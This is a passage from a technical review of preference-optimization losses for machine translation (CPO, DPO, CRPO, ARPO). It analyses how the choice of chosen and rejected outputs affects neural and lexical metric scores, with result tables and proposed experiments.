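The ALMA result is more relevant here because ALMA is the base model. Removing its translations from the pool leaves only pairs of GPT-4 and reference translations, so the model's own output is never rejected or chosen, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But ALMA's translations had the lowest average score of the three sources when translating out of English, so they probably supplied many of the rejected outputs in that direction. CPO's gain on neural metrics there may depend on pushing the model away from its own translations.

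This suggests that the same push may produce both the gain on neural metrics and the loss on lexical ones. If so, removing ALMA's translations would reduce both. But the ablation reports only neural metrics, and it doesn't test a pool without the references, which is the case that turned out to matter for chrF.

### A possible explanation: the starting margin

CPO's loss may explain why references would cause trouble only with this objective. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and neither team reported it as a result.

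A human reference may use phrasing that the model would rarely produce. If that reference is the chosen output and the model's own translation is the rejected one, the pair would start at a negative margin, where CPO pushes hardest against the rejected output. SFT doesn't push against the rejected output at all, and DPO starts every pair with the same weight.

Suppose the model gives its own 30-token translation a log-probability of −30, GPT-4's translation −45 and the reference −60, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14. These numbers are made up, and a limited search found no real measurements. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weights on the rejected outputs would be as follows.

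| Chosen | Rejected | Starting margin | Weight in CPO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Base model | −30 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4 | Base model | −15 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Base model | Base model (another sample, −28) | −2 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Base model | GPT-4 | +15 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| Base model | Reference | +30 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Suppose the reference beats the model's translation in half of the pairs and loses in the other half. DPO would initially divide its push equally between the two sources. CPO would direct 95% of it at the model's own translations, even though the two sources did equally well on the metric. For margins of equal size and opposite sign, the ratio of the two weights is $e^{\beta m}$, where $m$ is the size of the margin. With these numbers, the ratio is $e^3$, or about 20.

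The balance within each pair also changes. If the software averages the likelihood term over 30 tokens, the pull toward a reference that beat the model's translation would be only 1.35 times the push away from that translation. For a pair in which the model's translation beat the reference, the ratio would be 8. If the software sums the term instead, the ratios are about 11 and 212, and the push looks too weak to do much damage. Whether the explanation is plausible therefore depends partly on whether the software averages or sums the likelihood term.

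#### What does it explain?

If references cause side effects because they start at negative margins, the single-system pool should be nearly harmless, and it was. Both of its outputs come from the same model, so their log-probabilities should usually be close. Training also pushes the model towards wording that is already likely under it.

The starting margin could also explain why CPO differs so little from SFT in translation into English. References are usually the rejected option there, so pairs that contain one would mostly start at a positive margin and get little weight. CPO would then behave much like SFT on those pairs. In translation out of English, references are preferred more often, the contrastive push is stronger, and CPO moves further from SFT on both kinds of metric.

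The explanation also fits CPO's one-point CometKiwi lead over DPO with the likelihood term, which differs from CPO only in using a frozen copy of the starting model. The lead appeared only in translation out of English, where the starting weights should matter most. The two models' chrF and BLEU scores would be a better test, because if the explanation is right, DPO with the likelihood term should lose less than CPO on both metrics.

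#### What counts against it?

The results with GPT-4's translations are the hardest to explain. If the model assigns these translations lower probability than its own, pairs with GPT-4's output as the chosen option should also start at a negative margin and push hard against the model's own translations. Yet CPO did no worse than SFT on chrF when the pool held only translations from GPT-4 and the base model. GPT-4's wording may be close enough to the model's own that the margins are small, or the probability that leaves one translation may go to others much like it. Both explanations are guesses without measured margins.

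ALMA may also give some of the references a higher probability than the example assumes, because it had trained on part of the FLORES-200 data before this experiment. Length matters too, because CPO doesn't correct for it. A short reference like the one for the Martelly sentence could have a higher log-probability than the longer translation it is paired with, even if its style is less probable under the model. The pair would then start at a positive margin.

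An unlikely chosen output also produces a larger gradient for each token, so when the reference is unlikely, CPO pushes the model harder both towards the reference and away from its own translation. We can't tell from the weights alone which effect is larger.

Work by Razin and colleagues suggests a different cause, similarity between the two outputs in a pair. They found that the chosen output loses the most probability when the model represents the two as similar. Two samples from one model are probably more similar than a sample and a human reference, so the single-system pool might be expected to do the most harm, but it did much less. The findings are compatible because Razin and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen output, not chrF, and probability could move between near-identical translations in the single-system pool without affecting quality. Still, the smaller harm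 from that pool suggests that similarity within pairs is not the main cause of the fall in lexical scores.

#### How could someone check?

Checking the starting margins requires no training. The preference pairs and models from both studies are public, so a researcher could run the base model once over each pair, record the two log-probabilities, and report the spread of margins for each combination of sources, such as reference over base model or GPT-4 over reference.

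The researcher would have to log the margin separately for each source, because the average margin that Hugging Face's trainer logs combines them all. If half the pairs in a pool had a margin of −30 and half had a margin of +30, the average would be zero.

The explanation would be wrong if reference-over-base pairs started near zero. If they started far below zero, it would still need a training experiment, because a large weight on the rejected output is harmful only if the resulting update makes the model worse.

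### Same chosen outputs, different rejected ones

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the rejected outputs, replacing each with a damaged copy of the chosen output. They made the copies by randomly deleting words with a probability of 0.15 and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 0.3. A 20-word sentence would lose about three words and have several others out of order.

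The SFT model belongs in the same comparison, since it imitated the same chosen outputs.

| Training | Into English: CometKiwi | Into English: xCOMET | Out of English: CometKiwi | Out of English: xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| CPO, damaged copies rejected | 82.18 | 88.23 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| CPO, real translations rejected | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

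When the rejected outputs are damaged copies, CPO's lead over SFT on CometKiwi shrinks from 3.32 points to 0.71 for translation out of English, and CPO scores slightly below SFT on xCOMET for translation into English. So the contrastive objective alone isn't enough to produce either the gain or the side effect. Both depend on which outputs it pushes the model away from.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that good rejected outputs matter. The starting margin may explain why. A competent model would give a scrambled sentence a very low probability. If the damaged copy's log-probability were 50 lower than the chosen output's, its weight would be 0.0007, and CPO would be almost identical to SFT. This is consistent with the idea that the model has nothing to learn from mistakes it would never make, because the loss gives little weight to rejected outputs that the model already avoids.

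The experiment used only neural metrics, so it would be useful to measure chrF and BLEU too for the model trained on damaged copies. If the lexical loss comes from pushing the model away from its own likely translations, this model should score close to SFT on both. If its scores still fell, contrastive training would be lowering them for some other reason.

### What else changed between the pools?

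The comparison of pools is good evidence that references matter, but removing them changes several other things at once.

A smaller pool makes the two outputs in a pair more alike in quality. If the candidates' scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the best and worst of three would differ by 1.69 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of two by 1.13. Removing the reference would therefore narrow the quality gap by about a third, even if references were no different from other candidates. A narrower quality gap gives CPO less to learn from, which might reduce both its neural gain and its side effects. The quality-matched pool is therefore a better comparison, and it is reassuring that the chrF gap shrank there too.

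However, matching the scores doesn't make the pairs equivalent, because a metric may give a human translation and a model's translation the same score when one is better. Pombal and colleagues' work gives some reason to worry about this, because a metric can be biased for or against a particular kind of output.

Some of the versions also discard samples, so the models did not all train on the same pairs. If the discarded sentences were harder or longer than the rest, removing them could affect the scores regardless of who wrote the translations. Training every model only on sentences that remain in all the versions would remove this difference, but the dataset would be smaller.

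All the runs start from ALMA-13B-LoRA, whose training data already included some of these references. Compared with ALMA, a recent model might write more like GPT-4 or less like the human references, so the effect of references could be smaller or larger.

They also use a single value of $\beta$, which is an important limit if the starting-margin explanation is right. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a pair that starts at −30 would get only 1.35 times the weight of one that starts at +30, instead of 20 times. A small $\beta$ would also weaken the preference term overall, so a fair test would have to raise that term's share of the loss.

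Finally, no one rated the translations, so for the ordinary mixed pool it is unclear whether removing the references fixes a real fault or only restores wording that scores well on lexical metrics. The lack of ratings matters less for the run in which references were always chosen, because every metric fell there.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The cleanest test would compare SFT, CPO, and DPO with the likelihood term, holding the chosen text fixed and varying only the source of the rejected text.

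One version of the experiment could use the human reference as the chosen output for every sentence. The rejected output would come from the base model in one run, GPT-4 in another and a different translation system in a third. Researchers could sample several translations from each system and keep those with matching scores and lengths, so that the rejected outputs are similar in quality across runs. A second version would use GPT-4's translation as the chosen output and take the rejected ones from the base model and two other systems.

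SFT ignores the rejected output, so it needs only one run for each set of chosen outputs. CPO and DPO with the likelihood term each need three runs per set. That makes seven runs per set and 14 in total, or 42 with three random seeds per run. Each run would be small if it followed the original recipe, so a university group could easily run the whole experiment.

The possible causes predict different patterns in chrF.

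| Cause of the fall | SFT | CPO | DPO with the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen outputs are bad targets | falls | falls | falls |
| Any contrast with a rejected output does harm | no fall | falls whoever wrote the rejected output | falls whoever wrote the rejected output |
| The pair starts at a negative margin | no fall | falls most when the base model wrote the rejected output | falls much less |
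| The two outputs are too similar | no fall | falls most for the most similar pairs | falls most for the most similar pairs |

The existing results count against bad targets as the whole explanation, because SFT on references kept its chrF, and also against the idea that any contrast does harm. The remaining two causes are harder to separate without DPO. DPO's frozen copy gives every pair the same weight at the start, but it doesn't make the two outputs less similar. If scores fell under CPO but not under DPO with the likelihood term, the starting margin would be the more likely cause.

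The weights would diverge during training even in DPO, as the model moved away from its frozen copy, so researchers should record the log-probabilities of both outputs throughout. These would also show whether the chosen references became less likely, as in likelihood displacement, or became more likely without improving the model's translations of new sentences. Human raters would need to read the output of at least the most extreme runs.

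### Has later work run any of it?

A limited search found no later study that varies both the objective and the source of the rejected outputs independently. Researchers still use the CPO loss, but mostly as a component of other methods.

*CRPO* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question of starting margins. It describes preference methods that train on a fixed dataset, including CPO, as sensitive to data quality, and it selects pairs with a score that combines reward with the model's own confidence. This assumes that confidence affects which pairs help. If it does, the model's initial probabilities matter as well as the judged quality of the outputs. But a better way to select pairs doesn't show which source of text causes the lexical fall.

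*M²PO* (2025) keeps the CPO loss but changes most of the setup around it. It builds a mixed pool of candidates, ranks them with a combination of fixed and changing signals, and trains on several pairs per sentence with an added constraint on the overall ranking. Because it makes these changes together, an improvement couldn't be credited to the pool alone.

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also adopts the loss unchanged. It applies CPO to pairs within one condition, such as translation with or without the surrounding text, and adds comparisons across the two conditions. This varies the information the model receives rather than who wrote the rejected output.

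There is some evidence from another base model. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for translating dialectal Arabic that applies CPO to a fine-tuned Gemma-4-12B-IT. The system collects translations from several models and outputs the one that agrees best with the others, choosing from four sources that include the CPO model. Removing any one of the four from that choice lowered spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works on pieces of words, by 0.13 to 0.42 points, so the CPO model's translations helped a lexical score. That doesn't contradict the ALMA results, because a model can score lower on average and still produce the best translation of some sentences.

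## Which chosen and rejected outputs work best?

In translation, the best chosen output seems to be the highest-scoring one available, and the best rejected output seems to be a flawed translation that the model is still likely to write. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested outputs of different quality in 2024, and a 2025 study also considered the model's own probabilities.

### Picking pairs by rank

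A pool of three translations gives little control over the quality of the chosen and rejected outputs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues could control both by drawing 50 samples per sentence from the base model. They sampled fairly cautiously, restricting the model at each step to the most likely tokens that together held about 60% of the probability.

They ranked the 50 samples by xCOMET without a reference, then found where the model's ordinary output, from greedy decoding, would fall in that ranking. The chosen output came from a set number of places above that point and the rejected one from a set number below:

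$$y_c = y^{(\min(50,\; b + o_c))}, \qquad y_r = y^{(\max(1,\; b - o_r))}$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ is the worst sample and $y^{(50)}$ is the best. The two offsets are $o_c$ and $o_r$, and $b$ is the rank of the first sample that scores at least as well as the ordinary output. If $b$ is 30 and both offsets are 10, sample 40 is chosen and sample 20 is rejected. If an offset runs past either end of the list, the rule uses the best or worst sample.

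The offsets control average quality across the dataset, but individual pairs still vary in quality. On an easy sentence, where all 50 samples are good, even the rejected one will be good.

### Nine combinations of quality

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built nine datasets by combining three quality levels for chosen outputs with three for rejected outputs. The model's ordinary outputs averaged 93.09 on xCOMET. The table gives the average gap between the chosen and rejected outputs in each dataset.

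| | Low chosen (93.60) | Middle chosen (95.77) | High chosen (98.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rejected (75.36) | 18.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| Middle rejected (84.54) | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| High rejected (92.15) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

They trained a CPO model on each dataset and compared the models' xCOMET scores on the 2022 WMT data. The best result came when the chosen outputs scored about 105% as high as the base model's and the rejected outputs about 90% as high, which matches the dataset with high chosen and middle rejected quality. Results were worse when the chosen outputs were barely better than the model's own, when the rejected outputs were very good or very bad, and when the gap between chosen and rejected outputs was very wide.

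A wide gap lowered the score only slightly, though. The model trained on the widest gap, 22.8 points, scored 90.9 across all ten directions. The best model scored about 91.2 and the base model about 89.9, if the averages into and out of English count equally. The widest gap therefore gave roughly three quarters of the best model's improvement over the base model, and the 0.3-point difference might disappear if the models were retrained with another random seed.

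The experiment also can't show whether the rejected output is too bad or the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is too wide, because lowering the rejected score while holding the chosen score fixed widens the gap by the same amount.

The percentages are specific to this model and metric. xCOMET scores cannot exceed 100, so if the base model already scored 96, no output could reach 105% of its score. Using the best available sample as the chosen output is probably the more general rule.

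Two runs with pairs from the multi-system pool suggest that the chosen output needs to be better than the model's own. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always chose the base model's translation and rejected a worse one from another source, CPO scored 91.75 on xCOMET for translation out of English, slightly below the untrained model's 91.91. Choosing translations with a high average score wasn't enough either. GPT-4's had the highest average of the three sources, but CPO scored only 90.50 when they were always chosen, while SFT on the same outputs reached 91.96.

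### How good was the optimised run?

Tuning the quality of the pairs brought the single-system pool level with the multi-system one. These are the results for translation out of English.

| Test data | Metric | Base | CPO, multi-system pool | CPO, optimised single-system pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2022 | xCOMET | 91.91 | 92.75 | 92.87 |
| WMT 2022 | CometKiwi | 81.17 | 83.60 | 83.47 |
| WMT 2022 | MetricX (lower is better) | 1.83 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
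| WMT 2022 | chrF | 49.49 | 47.69 | 49.11 |
| WMT 2022 | BLEU | 28.28 | 25.63 | 27.57 |
| WMT 2023 | xCOMET | 86.19 | 88.09 | 88.50 |
| WMT 2023 | CometKiwi | 73.08 | 76.75 | 76.87 |
| WMT 2023 | chrF | 47.31 | 44.29 | 46.48 |

On the 2022 data, the optimised run kept 95% of the multi-system pool's CometKiwi gain, while the quality-matched single-system run kept 72%. The two runs had almost the same chrF, so the smaller lexical loss came from the single-system pool, and the tuning mainly recovered the neural scores.

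The 2023 results are the fairer test, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues picked the best combination by its score on the 2022 data. In 2023, the optimised run did slightly better than the multi-system one on both neural metrics, but its chrF was 0.83 points below the base model's, so some of the side effect remained. For translation into English, the two pools gave similar results. On the 2022 data, the optimised run scored 89.58 on xCOMET and the multi-system one scored 89.95.

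The chrF scores of the pairs may help explain the smaller chrF loss. In all nine datasets, the chosen outputs had a higher average chrF than the rejected ones, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. In the multi-system pairs, the rejected outputs had the higher average, at 78.48 compared with 75.95 for the chosen outputs. Both averages are high because every human reference scores 100 against itself.

If the other translations averaged about 60, references made up roughly 40% of the chosen outputs and 46% of the rejected ones. CPO therefore trained the model away from reference wording slightly more often than towards it. This can't fully explain the fall in chrF, which was much larger when references were always chosen.

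### Why does an easy rejected output teach little?

When Xu and colleagues used damaged copies of the chosen translations as the rejected ones, CPO's CometKiwi gain on translation from English fell by about 85%. On a smaller, older version of CometKiwi, which they did not use to pick the preference pairs, the gain fell from 0.86 points to 0.23.

One likely reason is that CPO gives very little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Another is that a scrambled copy mostly contrasts good word order with bad, which the model has already learned, so even a large update away from the scrambled copy would do little to stop the model from omitting a clause.

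DPO with the likelihood term could help separate these reasons, because it gives every pair the same weight at the start. If damaged copies were nearly useless with that objective too, CPO's small starting weight would not be the main problem.

A rejected output can be bad because it has a low score, a low probability under the model, or both. The damaged copies probably have both. The low-scoring samples in the nine datasets probably have only a low score, because the model produced them itself. The 2025 method Confidence-Reward driven Preference Optimization (CRPO) treats score and probability separately.

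### CRPO: combining reward with confidence

*CRPO* describes a way of selecting pairs, which a developer can use with different losses. It calls a translation's metric score its reward, $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence is the log-probability that the model gives the translation before training. The method has two versions:

$$\text{CR}^{+} = K\,[R(y_c) - R(y_r)] - d_{\text{ref}}$$

$$\text{CR}^{\times} = -\,[R(y_c) - R(y_r)]\; d_{\text{ref}}$$

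As before, $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin under the frozen starting model. Both scores are high when the metric rates the chosen output well above the rejected one but the model assigns the rejected one a higher probability. The constant $K$, set to 50, puts rewards and log-probabilities on a similar scale.

CR+ estimates how far training should move the margin. If the trained model's log-probabilities followed the rewards, its margin would be $K$ times the reward difference. Subtracting the starting margin from this value gives the estimate.

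CR× comes from the value of CPO's preference term, which is largest when the starting margin is most negative. It multiplies that margin by the reward difference, which gives less weight to pairs with close metric scores, since these may be ranked wrongly. DPO's loss would not work here because it starts at the same value for every pair.

For each sentence, the chosen output is the sample with the highest reward. The rejected output is the sample with the highest CR score, provided that the model assigns it a probability at least about as high as that of the chosen output. For the invented candidates below, suppose the chosen translation has a reward of 0.95 and a log-probability of −40.

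| Possible rejected output | Reward | Log-probability | Reward gap | CR+ | CR× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small omission | 0.85 | −30 | 0.10 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear mistranslation | 0.60 | −38 | 0.35 | 19.5 | 0.7 |
| Garbled sentence | 0.30 | −70 | 0.65 | 2.5 | −19.5 |

Choosing the largest reward gap would select the garbled sentence. CRPO discards that sentence because the model already gives it a very low probability. CR+ selects the mistranslation, while CR× selects the omission, which the model is especially likely to write.

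#### The results

The CRPO team tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter ALMA, using about 24,000 source sentences and 64 samples for each. The reward was the average of mid-sized versions of xCOMET and CometKiwi. They trained with DPO plus a likelihood term and compared CRPO with several ways of using the same samples:

- SFT on the highest-reward sample.
- RSO, which keeps eight samples at random but favours those with high rewards.
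- RS-DPO, which keeps every pair whose reward gap passes a threshold.
- MBR selection, which scores the samples against one another with BLEURT and pairs the best with the worst.

They also trained on Xu and colleagues' original pairs and on pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward samples. The table gives averages over ten directions, multiplied by 100. CRPO's selection did not use the first three metrics.

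| Training data | Older CometKiwi | COMET-22 | BLEURT | xCOMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 81.40 | 85.59 | – | 92.03 | 73.06 |
| SFT on best sample | 81.49 | 85.63 | – | 92.43 | 73.38 |
| RS-DPO, stricter threshold | 81.40 | 85.53 | 74.04 | 92.05 | 73.11 |
| Xu and colleagues' pairs | 81.68 | 85.81 | 74.44 | 92.74 | 73.71 |
| MBR, best and worst | 81.74 | 85.89 | 74.63 | 92.40 | 73.57 |
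| RSO | 81.97 | 85.98 | 74.51 | 92.77 | 74.03 |
| Highest and lowest reward | 81.94 | 85.94 | – | 92.51 | 73.87 |
| CRPO with CR× | 82.17 | 86.12 | 74.90 | 93.07 | 74.51 |
| CRPO with CR+ | 82.18 | 86.18 | 74.97 | 93.11 | 74.62 |

CRPO scored highest on all five metrics, including BLEURT, the metric that MBR selection had used to pick its pairs. But the differences are small. CR+ beat RSO by 0.20 points on COMET-22, and Kocmi and colleagues estimate that the gap must be 0.56 points for the metric to agree with human judgement 80% of the time. The lead was 0.34 points for translation out of English and 0.06 for translation into English.

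Three of the methods in the table take their chosen outputs from the same highest-reward samples: SFT on the best sample, training on pairs of highest and lowest reward, and CRPO. Using the lowest-reward sample as the rejected output added 0.31 points of COMET-22 over SFT, and using CR+ to pick the rejected output added another 0.24. The choice of rejected output therefore mattered almost as much as having one. However, CRPO drops sentences with no suitable rejected output, so the training sentences were not identical.

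When the team set $K$ to zero and picked pairs by confidence alone, measured as the difference in log-probability, COMET-22 fell to 85.92.

RS-DPO's poor result suggests that requiring a wide gap can also leave the training data with far more examples from some translation directions than others. With one threshold, RS-DPO kept about three pairs per sentence for English to Chinese but found a suitable pair for only 20% of the English-to-German sentences.

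The selection method also worked with CPO, which reached 86.07 on COMET-22 with CR+ pairs and 85.87 with Xu and colleagues' pairs. Under DPO, adding Xu and colleagues' pairs to CRPO's pool raised the CR+ score only from 86.18 to 86.22, so the model's own samples accounted for nearly all the benefit.

On NLLB-1.3B, an older translation model with a different architecture, SFT on the best sample lowered COMET-22 from 83.62 to 82.01, while CRPO raised it to 84.69. RSO reached 84.66, so these results support using a rejected output much more strongly than they support using CRPO to select it.

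The team reported no lexical metrics or human ratings for any of these models. CRPO's effect on chrF and BLEU is therefore unknown.

### When does an output's probability rise?

A theoretical account of DPO helps explain why the two outputs in a pair can't be judged separately. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare an output's true chance of winning with the chance implied by the model. The true chance is an average over the competitors it meets in the training data. The implied chance of output $y$ beating $y'$ is

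$$\sigma\big(f(y) - f(y')\big), \qquad f(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A small DPO training step raises an output's probability if its true chance of winning is higher than the model's implied chance, and lowers it if the true chance is lower. The probability stays the same if the two chances are equal or the output never appears in the data. The size of the change also depends on how often the output appears.

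At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the implied chance that either output in a pair is preferred is 50%. An output that wins 70% of its comparisons will gain probability at first, until its implied chance of winning also reaches 70%. A translation that scores 90 could therefore gain probability if its competitors score 80, or lose it if they score 95.

#### Applying the theory to CPO

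CPO's preference term implies that the chosen output wins with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the margin. If the rejected output is a damaged copy and the margin is 50, that probability is already 99.3%, so there is little left to correct. At a margin of −10, it is only 27%. This is an inference from the formula, and it leaves out the likelihood term.

The extension seems to explain why CRPO's pairs suit CPO, since they start at margins near or below zero, but the starting weight can't account for all of CRPO's benefit. The pairs also helped under DPO with a likelihood term, where every pair starts with an implied chance of 50%. CR+ scored slightly higher there than under CPO, 86.18 against 86.07 on COMET-22. A simpler explanation is that CRPO's rejected outputs are mistakes the model often makes, so making them less likely changes more of what it writes.

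#### Where the theory stops working

The theorem assumes that training can change one output's probability without affecting the others. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption with one training step on a single pair. As predicted, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this likelihood displacement partly to related responses influencing one another. The theorem is therefore a guide to the direct effect of each comparison, but not to the final probabilities in a real language model.

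Kim and colleagues also studied a much simpler model that outputs a single number and receives a higher reward the closer that number is to a target. They compared pairs of random responses with pairs that contained the best of several responses and one random response. Using the best response strengthened the training signal most when the model was far from the target. Close to the target, the signal could still be stronger, but the loss became flatter, which can make it harder to find the best setting.

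In a test, an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with better responses in place of the original chosen ones won 52.7% of comparisons against a version trained with ordinary DPO. A second round of improvement raised the win rate to 58.6%.

### Where do the accounts disagree?

All of these approaches favour a good chosen output, but they differ on how bad the rejected one should be. Results on the nine datasets suggest avoiding very low scores. CRPO would use a very low-scoring translation as the rejected output if the model were likely to write it, and the low score would count in favour of using it. Both findings could be right if the model rarely writes most of the worst samples in the nine datasets, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not report the log-probabilities needed to check this.

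Findings outside translation also conflict. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected response with a reward about two standard deviations below the mean when DPO trains on a model's own samples. As a shortcut, it uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. If rewards were normally distributed, the worst of five would average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is a higher reward than the paper recommends.

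*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that training worked better when the chosen and rejected outputs were further apart in score. It compared models trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of one point, two points, and at least three points. The models scored 80.9, 82.9 and 83.2 on one measure of instruction following. The proposed reason is that a scoring model is less likely to misrank a pair when the gap is large. Most of the gain came from moving from one point to two, so a moderate gap may be enough to avoid most of those errors.

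The evidence is mixed on whether near misses make good rejected outputs. Xu and colleagues deliberately used them. But results on the nine datasets were worse when the rejected outputs were almost as good as the model's ordinary ones, and Razin and colleagues found that training can lower the probability of the chosen output when the rejected one is similar. A small difference in score also makes it more likely that the worse output is labeled as chosen.

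A direct test would fix the rejected output's xCOMET score and vary only its probability under the base model. With 50 samples per sentence, researchers could often find two translations with nearly equal scores but different log-probabilities, then train one CPO model with the more likely translations as rejected outputs and another with the less likely ones. They should also measure chrF and BLEU, because selecting pairs that improve neural metrics could bring back some of the loss on these lexical metrics that the single-system pool had reduced. CRPO favours pairs with negative starting margins, and CPO pushes hardest against the rejected outputs in those pairs.

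## Can a changed loss keep the gain and limit the side effects?

At least one changed loss seems to avoid the side effects in translation. Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO) raised neural scores without lowering BLEU, on data where CPO lowered BLEU by four to six points. But the comparison did not include a model trained with more SFT on the same chosen outputs, so it's unclear how much of ARPO's gain still comes from the rejected outputs. Two related losses, Bounded-DPO and DPO-Shift, also weaken the push away from the rejected output. Their developers tested them on chat models, with little attention to side effects.

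### ARPO: a weaker push when the outputs are alike

Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) introduced the ARPO loss in *X-ALMA*, which extended the ALMA translation models from six languages to 50. ARPO addresses a problem they call over-rejection. Rejected translations have to be good to be useful, so they often differ from the chosen ones by only a few words. A loss that penalizes the whole rejected translation therefore also penalizes most of the chosen one, and the model's style drifts away from that of the chosen translations.

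A shared opening can't cause this in CPO, because it cancels out of the margin. Shared words after the first difference don't cancel exactly, because the model's probability for each word depends on everything before it.

ARPO multiplies the rejected output's log-probability by a factor $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \tau \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]\Big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

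$$\tau = \min\big(e^{\eta z} - 1,\; 1\big), \qquad z = \left|\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an output, so $z$ is the gap between the two average log-probabilities per token. The team set $\eta$ to 1.5. If the averages are equal, $\tau$ is 0 and the loss does not penalize the rejected output. Once $z$ reaches 0.46, where one output's tokens are typically about 1.6 times as likely as the other's, $\tau$ is 1 and the loss is ordinary CPO.

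Suppose two 20-token translations have log-probabilities of −20 (chosen) and −22 (rejected), so $z$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.16. CPO's preference term would lower the rejected output's log-probability and raise the chosen one's with equal weights of 0.045. In ARPO, the weight on the rejected output falls to 0.014 and the weight on the chosen one rises to 0.084. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the preference term becomes a second, smaller likelihood term, and ARPO becomes SFT with a slightly higher weight.

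These weights treat $\tau$ as a constant within each update. But $\tau$ depends on the model's own probabilities, and the formula doesn't specify whether the gradient passes through it. If it does, training can lower the loss by driving the two averages apart, and the push in this example would be 0.17, nearly four times CPO's. ARPO works as described only if the software holds $\tau$ constant during each update.

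The factor also measures closeness in probability, not wording. Two unrelated sentences can have the same average log-probability. If two 20-token translations differ in only one token, which has a probability of 0.5 in one and 0.001 in the other, $\tau$ is already 0.59.

#### The comparison with other losses

The base model was X-ALMA after SFT, built on a 13-billion-parameter ALMA model. The chosen output was the human reference or, for some pairs in high-resource languages, GPT-4o's revision of the model's translation. The rejected output was always the model's own translation. The X-ALMA team chose not to rank candidates with a metric, so its neural scores are less open to metric interference than those in the ALMA studies.

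They compared the losses on six languages (Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese and Korean). SimPO has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens.

| Training | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, out of English | xCOMET, out of English | BLEU, into English | xCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 64.6 |
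| DPO + likelihood term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| SimPO + likelihood term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 | 26.6 | 76.5 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

ARPO is the only loss in the table that beats the starting model in every column. CPO gained almost nothing on the neural metrics and lowered BLEU in both directions, whereas in the ALMA studies BLEU fell mostly in translation out of English. The data may explain the difference. References were often the chosen output here in both directions, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got their worst CPO result when references were always chosen.

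If CPO's side effects come from pairs that start at a negative margin, DPO with a likelihood term should lose much less BLEU than CPO. In the table, it lost about three quarters as much, which counts against the starting margin as the main cause on these data. The result isn't decisive, because X-ALMA had already trained on the references and may have given them probabilities close to those of its own translations. The margins would then be near zero, and the two loss functions would start out much the same.

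Because ARPO is identical to CPO for pairs with $z$ above 0.46, its better results must come from pairs below that value. This fits the team's claim that similar pairs cause the damage, to the extent that $z$ measures similarity.

SimPO's collapse may be partly due to its settings. The X-ALMA team used a $\beta$ of 0.1 throughout, but SimPO's developers recommend much larger values. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed that advice in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trying $\beta$ values of 2 and 10.

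ARPO raised COMET-22 over the starting model in all 98 translation directions, covering 50 languages, and raised xCOMET in 95 of them. The COMET-22 gains are small, averaging between 0.1 and 0.6 points in each of eight language groups, and only one group's average reaches Kocmi and colleagues' threshold of 0.56.

#### Is the problem solved?

ARPO meets one of the two requirements here, since the team reported a lexical metric and it didn't fall. It doesn't meet the other, because the team didn't compare it with a model given further SFT on the chosen outputs. The SFT row in the table is the model before preference training, which had learned from the references but not from GPT-4o's revisions. This control is especially important for ARPO because it becomes SFT on the pairs it treats as most alike, so more imitation could account for part of its gain of half a COMET-22 point.

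The team's explanation of CPO's drop in BLEU is also milder than the term "over-rejection" suggests. They describe most of CPO's translations as accurate but different in style, with a few errors hidden among the harmless changes. ARPO keeps the style closer to the chosen outputs, and they argue that this also removes the errors. The rise in neural scores supports this claim, but human readers would have to count the errors to confirm it.

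### Bounded-DPO: a limit on what lowering the rejected output can achieve

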